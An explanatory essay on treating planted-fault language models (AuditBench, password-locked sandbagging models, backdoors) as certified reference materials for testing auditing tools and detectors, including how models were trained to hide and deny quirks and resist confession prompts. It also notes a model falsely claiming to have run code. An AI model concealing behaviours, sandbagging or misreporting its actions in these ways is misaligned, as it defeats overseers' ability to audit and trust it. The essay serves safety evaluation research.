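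In transcript distillation, a model learns from conversations in which another model demonstrates the behaviour. For each behaviour, an AI model first proposed 3,000 test situations, including borderline cases in which the behaviour should not appear, and expanded each into a conversation plan. A version of Claude Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful then played the assistant, PRISM-4, while another model played the user. Claude was instructed to show the behaviour in the relevant context and deny having it. Sheshadri and colleagues added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that Llama would behave normally elsewhere, then fine-tuned it for one pass over all 6,000 transcripts, training only on the assistant's messages. They therefore know that Llama was trained to imitate Claude acting out a short description, including any mannerisms that ran through Claude's performances.

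Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on descriptions of a behaviour rather than examples of it. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of how researchers discovered the behaviour in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. A smaller Claude model turned this material into 40,000 documents about evaluations that never took place. After fine-tuning on these documents, Llama shows the behaviour when told that it is PRISM-4. Marks and colleagues had earlier used such documents in making a model with a hidden objective. The makers know exactly what information about PRISM-4 Llama was trained on, but they could not be sure beforehand that it would act accordingly, so Sheshadri and colleagues tested this. All 56 finished models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

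Many of the models also readily admitted to the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues put the rate at about 9% of test prompts for models trained on transcripts and about 51% for those trained on documents. The documents do state that PRISM-4 denies its quirk, but they also describe the quirk in plain words, which may make it easier for the model to repeat them. An auditor who can simply ask learns little about the auditing method, so Sheshadri and colleagues added a second round of training:

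1. An AI model invents ways of extracting a confession, such as direct questions, role-play and tricks. In some runs it also supplies the first words of the reply, for instance the opening of a supposed secret note.
2. It tries them on Claude, which is again playing PRISM-4.
3. A classifier scores each reply for how much it gives away, and another model rewrites the revealing ones.
4. Sheshadri and colleagues train a second adapter and add it to the first. One version imitates the rewritten replies. The other uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from replies marked good or bad, so the original confessions serve as examples of what to avoid.
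5. Both versions also train on 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, so that it does not fade.

After KTO, confessions fell to about 1% of test prompts for the transcript models and 2% for the document models. The models therefore rarely confess when given the kinds of prompts their makers tried, but this could be a learned habit of not mentioning a topic rather than secret-keeping in any richer sense. The training data also uses attacks that worked on Claude, and different attacks might work on Llama.

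Developers can also be wrong about how they trained a model, so training records are good evidence about a reference model only if somebody has checked them against the model itself. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned thousands of audit transcripts, they noticed that models trained with KTO often continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened because, in about 11% of the KTO training pairs on average, the reply marked as good was a user's message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. A chemist would treat the retrained models as a new batch that needs a new certificate. Smaller errors are possible too. The announcement of AuditBench names the base of a second, smaller set of models as Qwen3-32B, while the paper names it as Qwen 3 14B.

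### Weights written from a program

Chemists can calculate the value of a standard from how they prepared it. Dissolving 100.0 milligrams of 99.9% pure lead in acid and making it up to one kilogram of solution gives 99.9 milligrams of lead per kilogram. This value follows from the weighing and the purity of the metal, and a later measurement only confirms it. There is no similar way to calculate how often a model will flatter users after fine-tuning on 3,000 demonstrations. The closest equivalent to the chemists' method is to set each of the model's parameters deliberately.

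*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) makes models with known behaviours by using a compiler to translate readable programs into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which compute on each position separately. One example program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

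Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and works out every value that each operation can produce. It translates each operation into a block for an attention or MLP layer, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after those it depends on. Every variable gets its own place in the list of numbers that the layers pass along. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices. In the example, an MLP layer marks each "x" as 1 and every other letter as 0, and an attention layer then averages the marks up to the current position. Researchers can compare an interpretability method's explanation of this network with the program.

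The resulting networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by adding a step that compressed the variables into fewer dimensions. They trained only this step, rewarding the compressed network for matching the original layer by layer. A compressed program for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, so even this limited training had made the makers' description of the mechanism wrong. The network seemed to have switched from marking an item's target position as one of several categories to storing it as a single number.

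Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a better compromise. They trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms, most of them taken from Tracr programs. Their method assigns each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. During training, it runs the network on one input but replaces a component's activations with those from another input. If the component carries out its step, the output should change exactly as the algorithm's would after the same swap, and training penalises any difference. The method also swaps the activations of components that have no assigned step and penalises any effect on the output, because these components could otherwise carry out part of the algorithm.

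The networks in InterpBench have weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. Tests on them showed that one of two methods for finding the part of a network that performs a task was clearly better, after earlier comparisons had failed to separate the two. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some components that should have been irrelevant affected the output. They acknowledge that the networks may not work exactly as described, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

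AI systems have recently made weight-writing much more capable. In Rivadeneira Quintero's *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent adds new components to language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, without training them. For an input *x*, a layer's result becomes

original(*x*) + *g*(*x*) · new(*x*),

where the gate *g*(*x*) is exactly zero unless the prompt has the form of the chosen task. The agent gave two models the ability to multiply numbers of up to 20 digits, although it could run them only on numbers of up to 6. On about a million tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated text, a model with modules for six other tasks assigned exactly the same probabilities to the next token as the unmodified model. Fine-tuning offers no comparable guarantee against leakage. The guarantee is not complete here either, since inputs that resemble the task can open the gate, and 4 of 45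 modules had small side effects.

Knowing the mechanism can also reveal faults that testing misses. In an earlier stage, the agent wrote modules for adding numbers of up to 30 digits, and each module solved all 3,000 test problems. But the agent noted that the modules can fail when several neighbouring columns of digits each add up to 9, because a carry then has to travel too far. Random test problems seldom contain such a run, and if a trained model had earned the same perfect score, nobody would have known to look for one.

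A simple trigger response is also a small program, so the same technique could probably plant one. Concealment is different because nobody has a program for it. Goworek and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write small networks directly. Its network for the computer game Breakout was a compiled strategy, and two AI models translated it back into code that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra did worse without a program to work from. People can recognise handwritten digits but cannot reduce the task to rules, and Astra's networks for it were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

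Compiling an already trained language model still leaves its behaviour unexplained. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) built a small story generator into a larger model, and it produced the same characters as the standalone version in every run they tested. They know all of the generator's arithmetic, but it learned its weights from stories, and the arithmetic does not explain why it prefers one continuation to another. Training networks in which most weights must be zero may be a more promising middle way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes such networks, whose remaining weights form compact, readable circuits for particular behaviours.

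A model that conceals something must at least be able to give answers about it that contradict its other behaviour. A network that sorts numbers cannot talk, so an auditor cannot question it and a deception probe has no honest and dishonest statements to compare. Each InterpBench model runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model combines many skills, any of which might hide the relevant one. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. An interpretability method that fails on a network whose program is known has a serious problem, but success there does not show that the method can find a hidden objective in Llama.

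### Matching the model to the job

Among models that can talk, the right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, sorts model organisms by purpose:

- **Worst-case** model organisms make a safety problem as hard as possible. If a method copes with them, it should also cope with real models. Ward puts password-locked models, sleeper agents (backdoored models that researchers use to test safety training) and AuditBench here.
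- **Natural** model organisms show how a fault could arise in realistic training. Researchers change something plausible in the training process, such as rewarding written reasoning that looks good to a monitor, and observe what happens.
- **Constructed** model organisms are attempts to build the feared system itself, by whatever means work. One example is a model that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained to scheme by giving it a written specification for scheming.

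Some readers of Ward's post could not see the difference between worst-case and constructed models, since makers optimise directly for the fault in both. Ward answered that a worst-case model must be difficult but not necessarily realistic, and that the reverse holds for a constructed model. Another reader objected to merely hoping that a worst-case model is harder than reality, and argued that model organisms can prove that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the model is harder.

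Those reasons are weak for AuditBench. Its models tend not to reveal their behaviours when asked directly, which makes auditing harder. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal activity, so faults that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training could be harder to find. A detector's miss rate on AuditBench therefore can't safely be treated as an upper limit on its miss rate for other models.

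Calling these models "model organisms" also overstates what researchers can learn from most of them. A laboratory mouse is a model organism because evolution shaped it much as it shaped other mammals. The AI counterpart would be a normally trained model that researchers study closely to learn about others like it. A model with a planted fault is closer to a disease model, such as a mouse strain that scientists have altered to develop liver tumours. These mice are often young and otherwise healthy, and a single altered gene may cause the disease. Human patients tend to be older, with weaker immune systems and more varied tumours, so a drug that cures the mice may fail in people. The mouse's tumour and the patient's can share a name and symptoms without being the same disease. Likewise, a model that Sheshadri and colleagues taught to flatter may behave like one that picked up flattery from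 its users' ratings, but the underlying mechanism may differ.

For some uses, it hardly matters that a model is artificial. An evaluator who wants to know whether a detector responds at all can use any well-documented planted fault, even an easy one, because a miss is informative however artificial the model. Two laboratories checking whether they run the same test in the same way mainly need an unchanging model with a behaviour they can both count. Backdoored and password-locked models suit both uses.

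Claims about a detector's error rates require more from the models. To argue that a detector misses *at most* a certain share of bad models, an evaluator needs worst-case models and evidence that real faults are no harder to find than theirs. Measuring specificity requires benign models, which Ward's types do not cover. The original Llama is a poor control because a detector could distinguish it from the others just by detecting that they had been fine-tuned. A better control would be a model trained in the same way but without the fault, for instance on ordinary conversations alone.

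Only constructed models are intended to contain strategic deception, and the doubts about labelling intent apply to them in full. Ward suggests building several such models by independent methods and trusting the features they share.

An evaluator who wants to predict how often a detector will miss accidental faults would want natural model organisms, but these are the hardest to certify. Their makers choose a change to the training process and then have to find out what behaviour it produced. The makers may have no trigger or list of intended responses to put on the certificate, and they may not be sure that the fault they noticed is the only one.

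## Measuring a reference model and writing its certificate

To certify a model's behaviour, its makers have to run the model on many prompts and count how often the behaviour appears. The rate with the trigger (the expression rate) and the rate without it (leakage) both depend on which prompts they choose and what they count as an instance, so neither rate is of much use to a second laboratory without the prompt list and counting rule.

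### Expression rate and leakage

Szablewski and colleagues needed these figures so that they could match their quirks across training methods, because a quirk that appears more often is easier to detect. Their models repeat false claims about baking cakes, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines when the subject is military. They gave each model 435 trigger prompts held out from its training and 1,000 general prompts screened to exclude the quirk's subject. The model answered each prompt once, and another language model judged whether the quirk appeared. They had compared this judge's verdicts with 500 labelled examples.

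In one set of models made from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the expression rate was 80.5% for submarines, 30.6% for cakes and 11.5% for Italian food. Most of the matched versions came close to these figures. Leakage averaged 0.14% across the trained models and never exceeded 1.0%, apart from some submarine models that Szablewski and colleagues left out of their main analysis. Models given the quirk only in a prompt instruction leaked far more, up to 12.5%.

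These rates should be compared with those of the original OLMo, which had no quirk training. It already mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its responses to the military prompts, so training added about 60 percentage points. For Italian food the baseline was only 3.0%, but the quirk is still easy to overlook because it appears in only 11.5% of the trained model's responses. An auditor who reads 20 responses to different trigger prompts has about a 9% chance (0.885²⁰) of never seeing it, which would be bad luck rather than a fault in the auditor's method.

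Leakage depends just as much on the control prompts. General chat prompts are very different from the trigger. Wang and colleagues used a closer control for their biased medical models: case descriptions that differ from the trigger set only in the triggering feature, such as the patient's age. A model can show no leakage on general chat prompts but still leak on these cases, for instance by choosing aggressive treatment for patients of every age. A certificate should therefore give leakage on both ordinary prompts and near misses like these.

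Different laboratories can also get very different rates for what should be the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues report a rate of about 71% for two of the cake-baking models, whereas Szablewski and colleagues report 23% to 34% for all their trained OLMo models with that quirk. Different prompts, a different judge or changes to the models between releases could each explain the gap. Even repeating a recipe can change the rate. Szablewski and colleagues ran one recipe for the cake quirk three times, changing only the order of the training examples, and got rates of 29.7%, 24.1% and 23.0%, although chance may account for part of the spread.

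### From a count to an uncertainty

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each AuditBench model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as an instance. Suppose that a model shows its behaviour in 45 of 50 such scenarios. The observed rate *p* is 90%, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true rates that are compatible with it:

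[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *n* = 50, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Even a score of 50 out of 50 would only show that the true rate is above about 93%. Fifty prompts are enough to show that the behaviour is present, but too few to reliably compare two models whose rates differ by ten points. With 435 prompts, the margin on the submarine figure of 80.5% is about ±4 points.

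The formula assumes that the responses are independent. A laboratory could also collect 50 responses by running five prompts ten times each, but responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. With *m* responses per prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* responses carry about as much information as *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. If *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 50 responses carry about as much information as nine independent ones. New prompts therefore add more information than repeats, unless the certificate covers only those five prompts.

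Leakage is often too rare for the ordinary margin of error to be useful. If a model shows none in 500 prompts, its calculated standard error is zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. It is better to find the highest rate *q* at which a run with no leakage would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 0.6%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of prompts. Szablewski and colleagues report leakage of 0.0 ± 0.0 for a model tested on 1,000 prompts, but the true rate could still be about 0.3%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would require about 30,000 responses with no leakage.

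Outside measurement may also show that a behaviour is weaker than users of the model assume. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly. They took 13 models from the smaller set, built on Qwen3-14B, and decided beforehand to accept only those that showed the behaviour in more than half of their responses and exceeded the original Qwen's rate by more than 20 percentage points. Seven qualified. The other six are not necessarily defective, since Kane and colleagues chose the threshold themselves. But a laboratory that ran its detector on all 13 and counted every model the detector did not flag as a miss could underestimate the detector's sensitivity.

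### Verifying an ability with a password

The property to certify in a password-locked model is the difference between its scores with and without the password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the rules that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners used to accept such models for a game. One team made the models, and another tried unsuccessfully to tell which were hiding an ability. A locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The gain had to be repeatable and statistically significant (*p* < 0.05 on McNemar's test at 100 samples). The password could not contain any help with the task, because a hint might raise the score of a model that was hiding nothing.

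McNemar's test relies on the model answering the same questions with and without the password. Questions that it gets right both times, or wrong both times, are no evidence about the password's effect. Let *b* be the number it gets right only with the password and *c* the number it gets right only without it. If the password made no difference, each of these *b* + *c* questions would be equally likely to count towards *b* or *c*. With *b* = 12 and *c* = 2, the score rises by 10 points, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 0.013, so the model passes. With *b* = 30 and *c* = 20, the score also rises by 10 points, but the probability is about 0.20 and the model fails, because so many answers changed in both directions that the gain could easily be chance.

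A pass is better evidence that a gain exists than of its size. In the first example, the 95% margin is about ±7 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 3 to 17. That is precise enough for a game with a yes-or-no answer. A certificate that gives the size of the gain needs more questions, and a thousand would reduce the margin to about ±2 points.

Benign models, unlike the others, were not allowed to score more than five points below the models they came from on the tasks in the game. Taylor and colleagues explain that nobody has a reliable way to verify that a model has really lost an ability. A supposedly benign model that scored worse might have learned to underperform in certain circumstances, which would make its label wrong.

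This rule was hard to satisfy. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of two benign models by around ten points on a set of computer-security puzzles, so the team left those combinations out. It also dropped tic-tac-toe for two models because they often ran out of time, which made testing slow or the results dependent on the computer. Makers of reference models would likewise have to choose between repairing a model and certifying it for fewer tasks.

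### Damage from training

Planting a behaviour in a model can also change the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues propose comparing each model organism with the model it was made from on general knowledge, quality of conversation, written reasoning and internal activations. For reasoning, a judge model tries to tell the two models' solutions to school mathematics problems apart, and a success rate near 50% means it cannot. For activations, they take the average difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text, translate it into words, and count how many relate to the planted behaviour.

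They also checked what 11 earlier papers on model organisms had measured. All of them reported the rate of the planted behaviour, but only four fully reported general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of conversation. They credit AuditBench with reporting only the behaviour rate, which is a little harsh, since Sheshadri and colleagues also report some checks for unintended behaviours and for loss of the ability to follow instructions.

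The damage can be considerable, and it can differ between models that show the planted behaviour equally often. Of the two cake-baking models with rates of about 71%, one responded normally to ordinary questions and the other kept repeating itself. Wang and colleagues also examined 80 models from Pando, a suite of small models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. These 80 had learned to answer with a bare yes or no. On a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original, they averaged 86% for conversation and 47% for the naturalness of their reasoning. Training the same rules in by direct preference optimisation recovered much of the loss.

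Wang and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues, who similarly found that many released model organisms follow instructions less well than their originals and have preferences that are less consistent with one another. A knowledge test can miss this damage, because most of the affected models still do well on it.

Some AuditBench models also mention their training material without being asked. Of 18,584 completions from the Qwen models trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden quirk as an established fact. If the sample is representative, roughly 3% of all completions revealed the quirk in response to an unrelated prompt. The models ran without their usual system prompt, so a certificate that required it would not have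 covered these runs. But an auditor who omitted the system prompt would have had an unrealistically easy task.

Reasoning also got worse. One of the Qwen-based models used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. A member of the AuditBench team replied that the team had trained these models without reasoning, in a new chat format that lacked the markers for it, and that this probably explained the degradation. The team's core results all came from the Llama models.

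Some researchers call such models "fried", but others think this overstates the damage. One critic accepts that the loss of coherent preferences may point to something real but finds the rest of the evidence of damage weak. This critic thinks the models' main drawback is that their quirks are too conspicuous for a demanding test of auditing methods. How much damage is acceptable depends on the use. A model that sometimes repeats itself is good enough for comparing two laboratories' counts, but a bad choice for calibrating a detector that might respond to the repetition.

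### Why a certificate cannot rule out other behaviours

Purity checks cover only the faults somebody thought to look for, and ordinary models already have others. For example, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Kane and colleagues' test prompts never elicited this behaviour, and only another group's large automated search had found prompts that did. Anyone who built a reference model on this Qwen model might carry the behaviour over without knowing it.

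*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that inspecting a model's weights does not always reveal a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

Their first construction works for any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of the key can produce. An application with a valid signature hidden in its digits gets whatever decision the firm wants, and all others get the normal one. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. Someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the check,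 so this result applies only to black-box testing.

The second construction withstands white-box inspection. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but hides a pattern in the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. Even if the bank examines the finished model, the data and those numbers, it has no efficient way to tell whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, those built on a particular type of random features and networks with a single hidden layer.

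Both results assume, like most of modern cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve with any feasible computation. They also assume a malicious trainer and a detector with limited computing time. The white-box proof does not extend to large language models, and nobody is hiding accidental faults. Detectors could therefore still work on many real backdoors, but the theorem rules out a general inspection that would let a buyer confirm that a model from an untrusted maker has no hidden behaviour. An honest maker knows what it planted, but it usually started from another company's model and cannot vouch for that model.

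*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor cannot have this kind of secrecy if it enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, as most backdoors in research on language models do. If training on *m* labelled examples teaches a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with *m* such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. Conversely, a rule that is too hard to learn from examples cannot be planted this way.

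Most simple backdoored reference models belong to this class, so a buyer who gets enough labelled triggers from the maker can reconstruct what sets off the behaviour. Nobody can supply labelled triggers for an unknown backdoor. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a trigger rule differs from detecting that a backdoor exists, and that the result does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights.

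Once somebody has thought of a behaviour to test for, fine-tuning may give better evidence of its absence than a set of prompts that fails to elicit it. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of the behaviour and measure how much the model adopts it. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less training. When they trained Qwen on examples of false claims to have run code, adjusting only 5% of an adapter's weights, the behaviour reached 64% of the level it reached with the whole adapter. For two control behaviours, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

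The auditor needs a guess at the behaviour and a suitable control, but does not need to know the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A certificate could report such tests for the behaviours it lists.

### Identical weights, different behaviour

A reference model is easier to keep constant than blood in one respect, because every uncorrupted copy of its weights file is identical, whereas NIST had to check that its vials matched. A user can check a copy by computing its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. But the model's responses also depend on the software and settings used to run it, which are not part of the file.

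A planted behaviour can depend on small details of formatting. One of the locked models made for Taylor and colleagues' game underperformed on the security puzzles when its list of tools was indented with the usual four spaces, but showed its full ability when the list was indented with two. A user whose software reformatted the list could switch off the planted behaviour by accident.

Ordinary models' behaviour also depends on the software that runs them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on a reference implementation and on five popular inference engines (the programs that load a model's weights and generate its text). They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and always selected the most probable next token. A version of DeepSeek R1 with seven billion weights solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference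 implementation but only 61.9% on the Ollama engine. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points across engines. These were extreme cases, and the mathematics scores of one of the Qwen models differed by only 0.4 points.

Much of the largest gap came from Ollama's default settings, which added a start marker before the prompt and penalised repetition. In separate tests on the DeepSeek model, removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. Users can correct such defaults once they know about them, but smaller differences remain.

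Computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* is not always equal to *a* + (*b* + *c*). *LLM-42* (2026) explains that an engine that processes several users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. A tiny difference can change one word, which then changes the rest of the response. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that responses can change with the type or number of graphics processors, even when the random seed is fixed and the engine always picks the most probable token.

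Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, changes the model itself. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) includes a model whose planted behaviour never appeared in tests at full precision but appeared in most responses after compression to 8 bits. Testing the full-precision version is therefore not enough to vouch for a compressed one, as *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) warns. Compression can also affect detectors. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a small study, the backdoors kept working at 8 bits, but successful detections fell from two in ten experiments to none.

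People who use a model through a hosting company may not know which version is answering. *Token Arena* (2026) covers 19 services that offer the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Their accuracy on a mathematics competition differed by roughly ten points, and the gap was linked to 8-bit versions. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots and acknowledges that some of its providers may serve compressed models without disclosing it.

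The makers of a reference model could supply the whole software environment along with the weights, or measure the model on several engines and include the spread of results in the uncertainty. In either case, the certificate should contain what Pape and colleagues ask researchers to report, including the engine and its version, the precision of the weights, the hardware, the generation settings and the handling of the chat template. Among 2,257 papers that ran models locally and offered no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the engine.

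### A specimen certificate

The specimen certificate below uses invented figures. Its model, RM-1, recommends a fictitious hotel chain to users who mention travelling with a child. A script can count these recommendations by searching for the chain's name, so the makers don't need a judge model, which might make errors or be withdrawn by its provider. The certificate grades values as certified, reference or information values, as NIST does.

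RM-1 shows the behaviour in 880 of 1,000 responses. The standard uncertainty from sampling is √(0.88 × 0.12/1,000), or 1.03 percentage points, and the makers add 1.5 points for differences between engines. The combined uncertainty is √(1.03² + 1.5²) = 1.82 points, and the stated margin is twice that, 3.6 points. A user who repeats the test with only 100 prompts has an additional sampling uncertainty of 3.25 points and should expect between 81 and 95 instances.

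| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Material | RM-1, one file of 8 billion weights at 16-bit precision, with its hash. A control model comes with it, made by the same training on conversations without the behaviour. |
| Intended use | Checking whether a detector responds to a known conditional behaviour. Unsuitable for estimating how often a detector misses faults that arose in ordinary training. |
| Behaviour and counting rule | The response contains the name "Lindholt". Script 1.0 does the counting. |
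| Trigger | The user asks for travel advice in English and mentions travelling with a child. |
| Certified value: expression rate | 88.0% ± 3.6% (95% confidence) on prompt list A: 1,000 prompts, one response each. |
| Certified value: leakage on near misses | 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 1.0%, on list B: the prompts of list A without the child. |
| Certified value: leakage on ordinary prompts | No instances in 3,000 prompts (list C); below 0.1% with 95% confidence. |
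| Baseline | The original model gave no instances on list A; below 0.3% with 95% confidence. |
| Reference values | Knowledge test: 67%, against 68% for the original. Conversation score: 98% of the original's. |
| Information value | RM-1 admitted the behaviour in 3 of 200 attempts to make it confess. One laboratory; no uncertainty given. |
| Traceability | All counts refer to lists A, B and C and to script 1.0, which come with the model. They have no link to SI units. |
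| Conditions of use | One of the three listed engines, in the listed version; the supplied chat template and system prompt; temperature 1; no repetition penalty; no additional start marker. |
| User's check | 81 to 95 instances in 100 prompts drawn at random from list A. If the result falls outside this range, look for a difference in software or settings before testing any detector. |
| Not covered | Compressed, merged or further trained copies; hosted versions; other languages; any behaviour not listed here. The makers do not certify that RM-1 has no other hidden behaviour. |
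| Validity | Five years from issue, provided that the hash matches and a listed engine still runs. |

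## From reference results to error rates

A single certified model is enough to check that a detector responds to a known fault. To estimate how often the detector misses bad models and how often it raises false alarms, evaluators need a set of reference models, some with a planted behaviour and some without. Most of the arithmetic comes from medicine, where researchers try a new diagnostic test on people whose condition they already know.

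### Setting a threshold

Most detectors produce a score, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold above which a model counts as bad. Take a detector that scores models from 0 to 100 (the figures here are invented). Ten bad reference models score 22, 35, 44, 51, 58, 63, 70, 76, 81 and 90. Of 19 benign ones, 17 score below 30 and the other two score 33 and 47. Three possible thresholds give these results:

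| Threshold | Bad models flagged | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 19 |
| 40 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 19 |
| 30 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 19 |

McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) used decision theory to choose such cutoffs for medical tests, and the right choice depended on which costs concerned the physician. Suppose a developer thinks 10% of the models it tests are bad. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 catches another tenth of the bad models (1% of all models) but also flags another nineteenth of the benign ones (4.7% of all models). The change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about five times as serious as a false alarm.

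Without benign references, the developer would have no reason to stop lowering the threshold at 30. At a threshold of zero, the detector catches every bad model because it flags everything. AuditBench has no benign references, since all 56 of its models carry a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues score an auditor on whether any of its ten guesses names the right behaviour. An auditor can't succeed at this by flagging every model, but the score doesn't measure specificity.

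A cautious evaluator might set the threshold at the highest benign score. If a new benign model comes from the same population as the *n* benign references, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it scores higher than all of them with probability 1/(*n* + 1). *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) discusses this argument, which underlies split conformal calibration. To keep the false-alarm rate down to 5%, the evaluator needs at least 19 benign references. With ten, the lowest achievable rate is 9%. These rates are averages over the sets of references the evaluator might have drawn. For a particular set of 19, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below 15%.

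A detector's error rates tend to look too low when they are measured on the same references used to choose its threshold. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, simulated studies that picked the best-looking cutoff and measured accuracy on the same cases. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies with 40 cases estimated them at about 90%, and studies with 200 cases at 86%. The usual remedy is to set the threshold on some of the references and measure the error rates on the rest. Models with the same behaviour should all go in the same group, or the detector will be tested on behaviours already used to set its threshold. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their auditing tools on 12 of their 56 models and kept those models in the main results, which may make the tools look slightly better than they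 are.

### Bounds from a perfect score

Suppose the evaluator has fixed the threshold, and the detector then catches all *n* bad models in a fresh set. If its true sensitivity is *s* and the models are independent, a perfect score has probability *s*<sup>*n*</sup>. As with the upper limit on leakage, the 95% bound is the value at which this result would still happen 5% of the time:

*s* = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

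The bound is 74% for 10 models, 81% for 14, and 95% for 56. A bound of 99% requires 299 models. A single miss makes a large difference in a small set. With 10 models, it lowers the bound from 74% to 61%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same expression for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn that such a trial doesn't show a treatment is harmless, and cite an earlier warning that a diagnostic study with no false negatives can encourage unreasonable optimism. The formula also applies to specificity: if a detector passes all ten benign models in a test, the evaluator can conclude only that its specificity is probably above 74%.

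The bound applies to the population that the references came from. In a drug trial, that population might be patients with a certain cancer who attend certain hospitals. Reference models come from whatever behaviours and training methods their makers thought of, and nobody has a list of misaligned models to sample from.

### Why 56 models are not 56 independent cases

The AuditBench models come in groups of four that share a behaviour. If a detector catches one model that flatters its users, it will probably catch the other three, so they add less information than three models with new behaviours would. The formula for repeated responses to one prompt, *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*], also applies here, with *m* = 4 models per behaviour and *ρ* the correlation between their results. If *ρ* = 0, all 56 models count in full, and a perfect score gives a bound of about 95%. If *ρ* = 0.5, they count as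 about 22 and the bound is about 87%. If *ρ* = 1, they count as 14 and the bound is 81%. The middle figure is rough because, as Noonan warns in the related case of thresholds, an effective sample size describes the variance and is not an exact substitute for *n* in a guarantee. We also can't estimate *ρ* from a perfect score, because the results don't vary. Without other evidence about *ρ*, it is safer to use 14.

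The correlation appears to be substantial. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their basic auditing agent 16 times on each model. It identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Success also varied with the training recipe. The error in the KTO data, since corrected, also affected a whole group of models. KTO models produced 2,235 of the 2,240 audit transcripts in which a model wrote the user's next message. A detector could have flagged half the original collection from this artefact alone, without responding to any planted behaviour.

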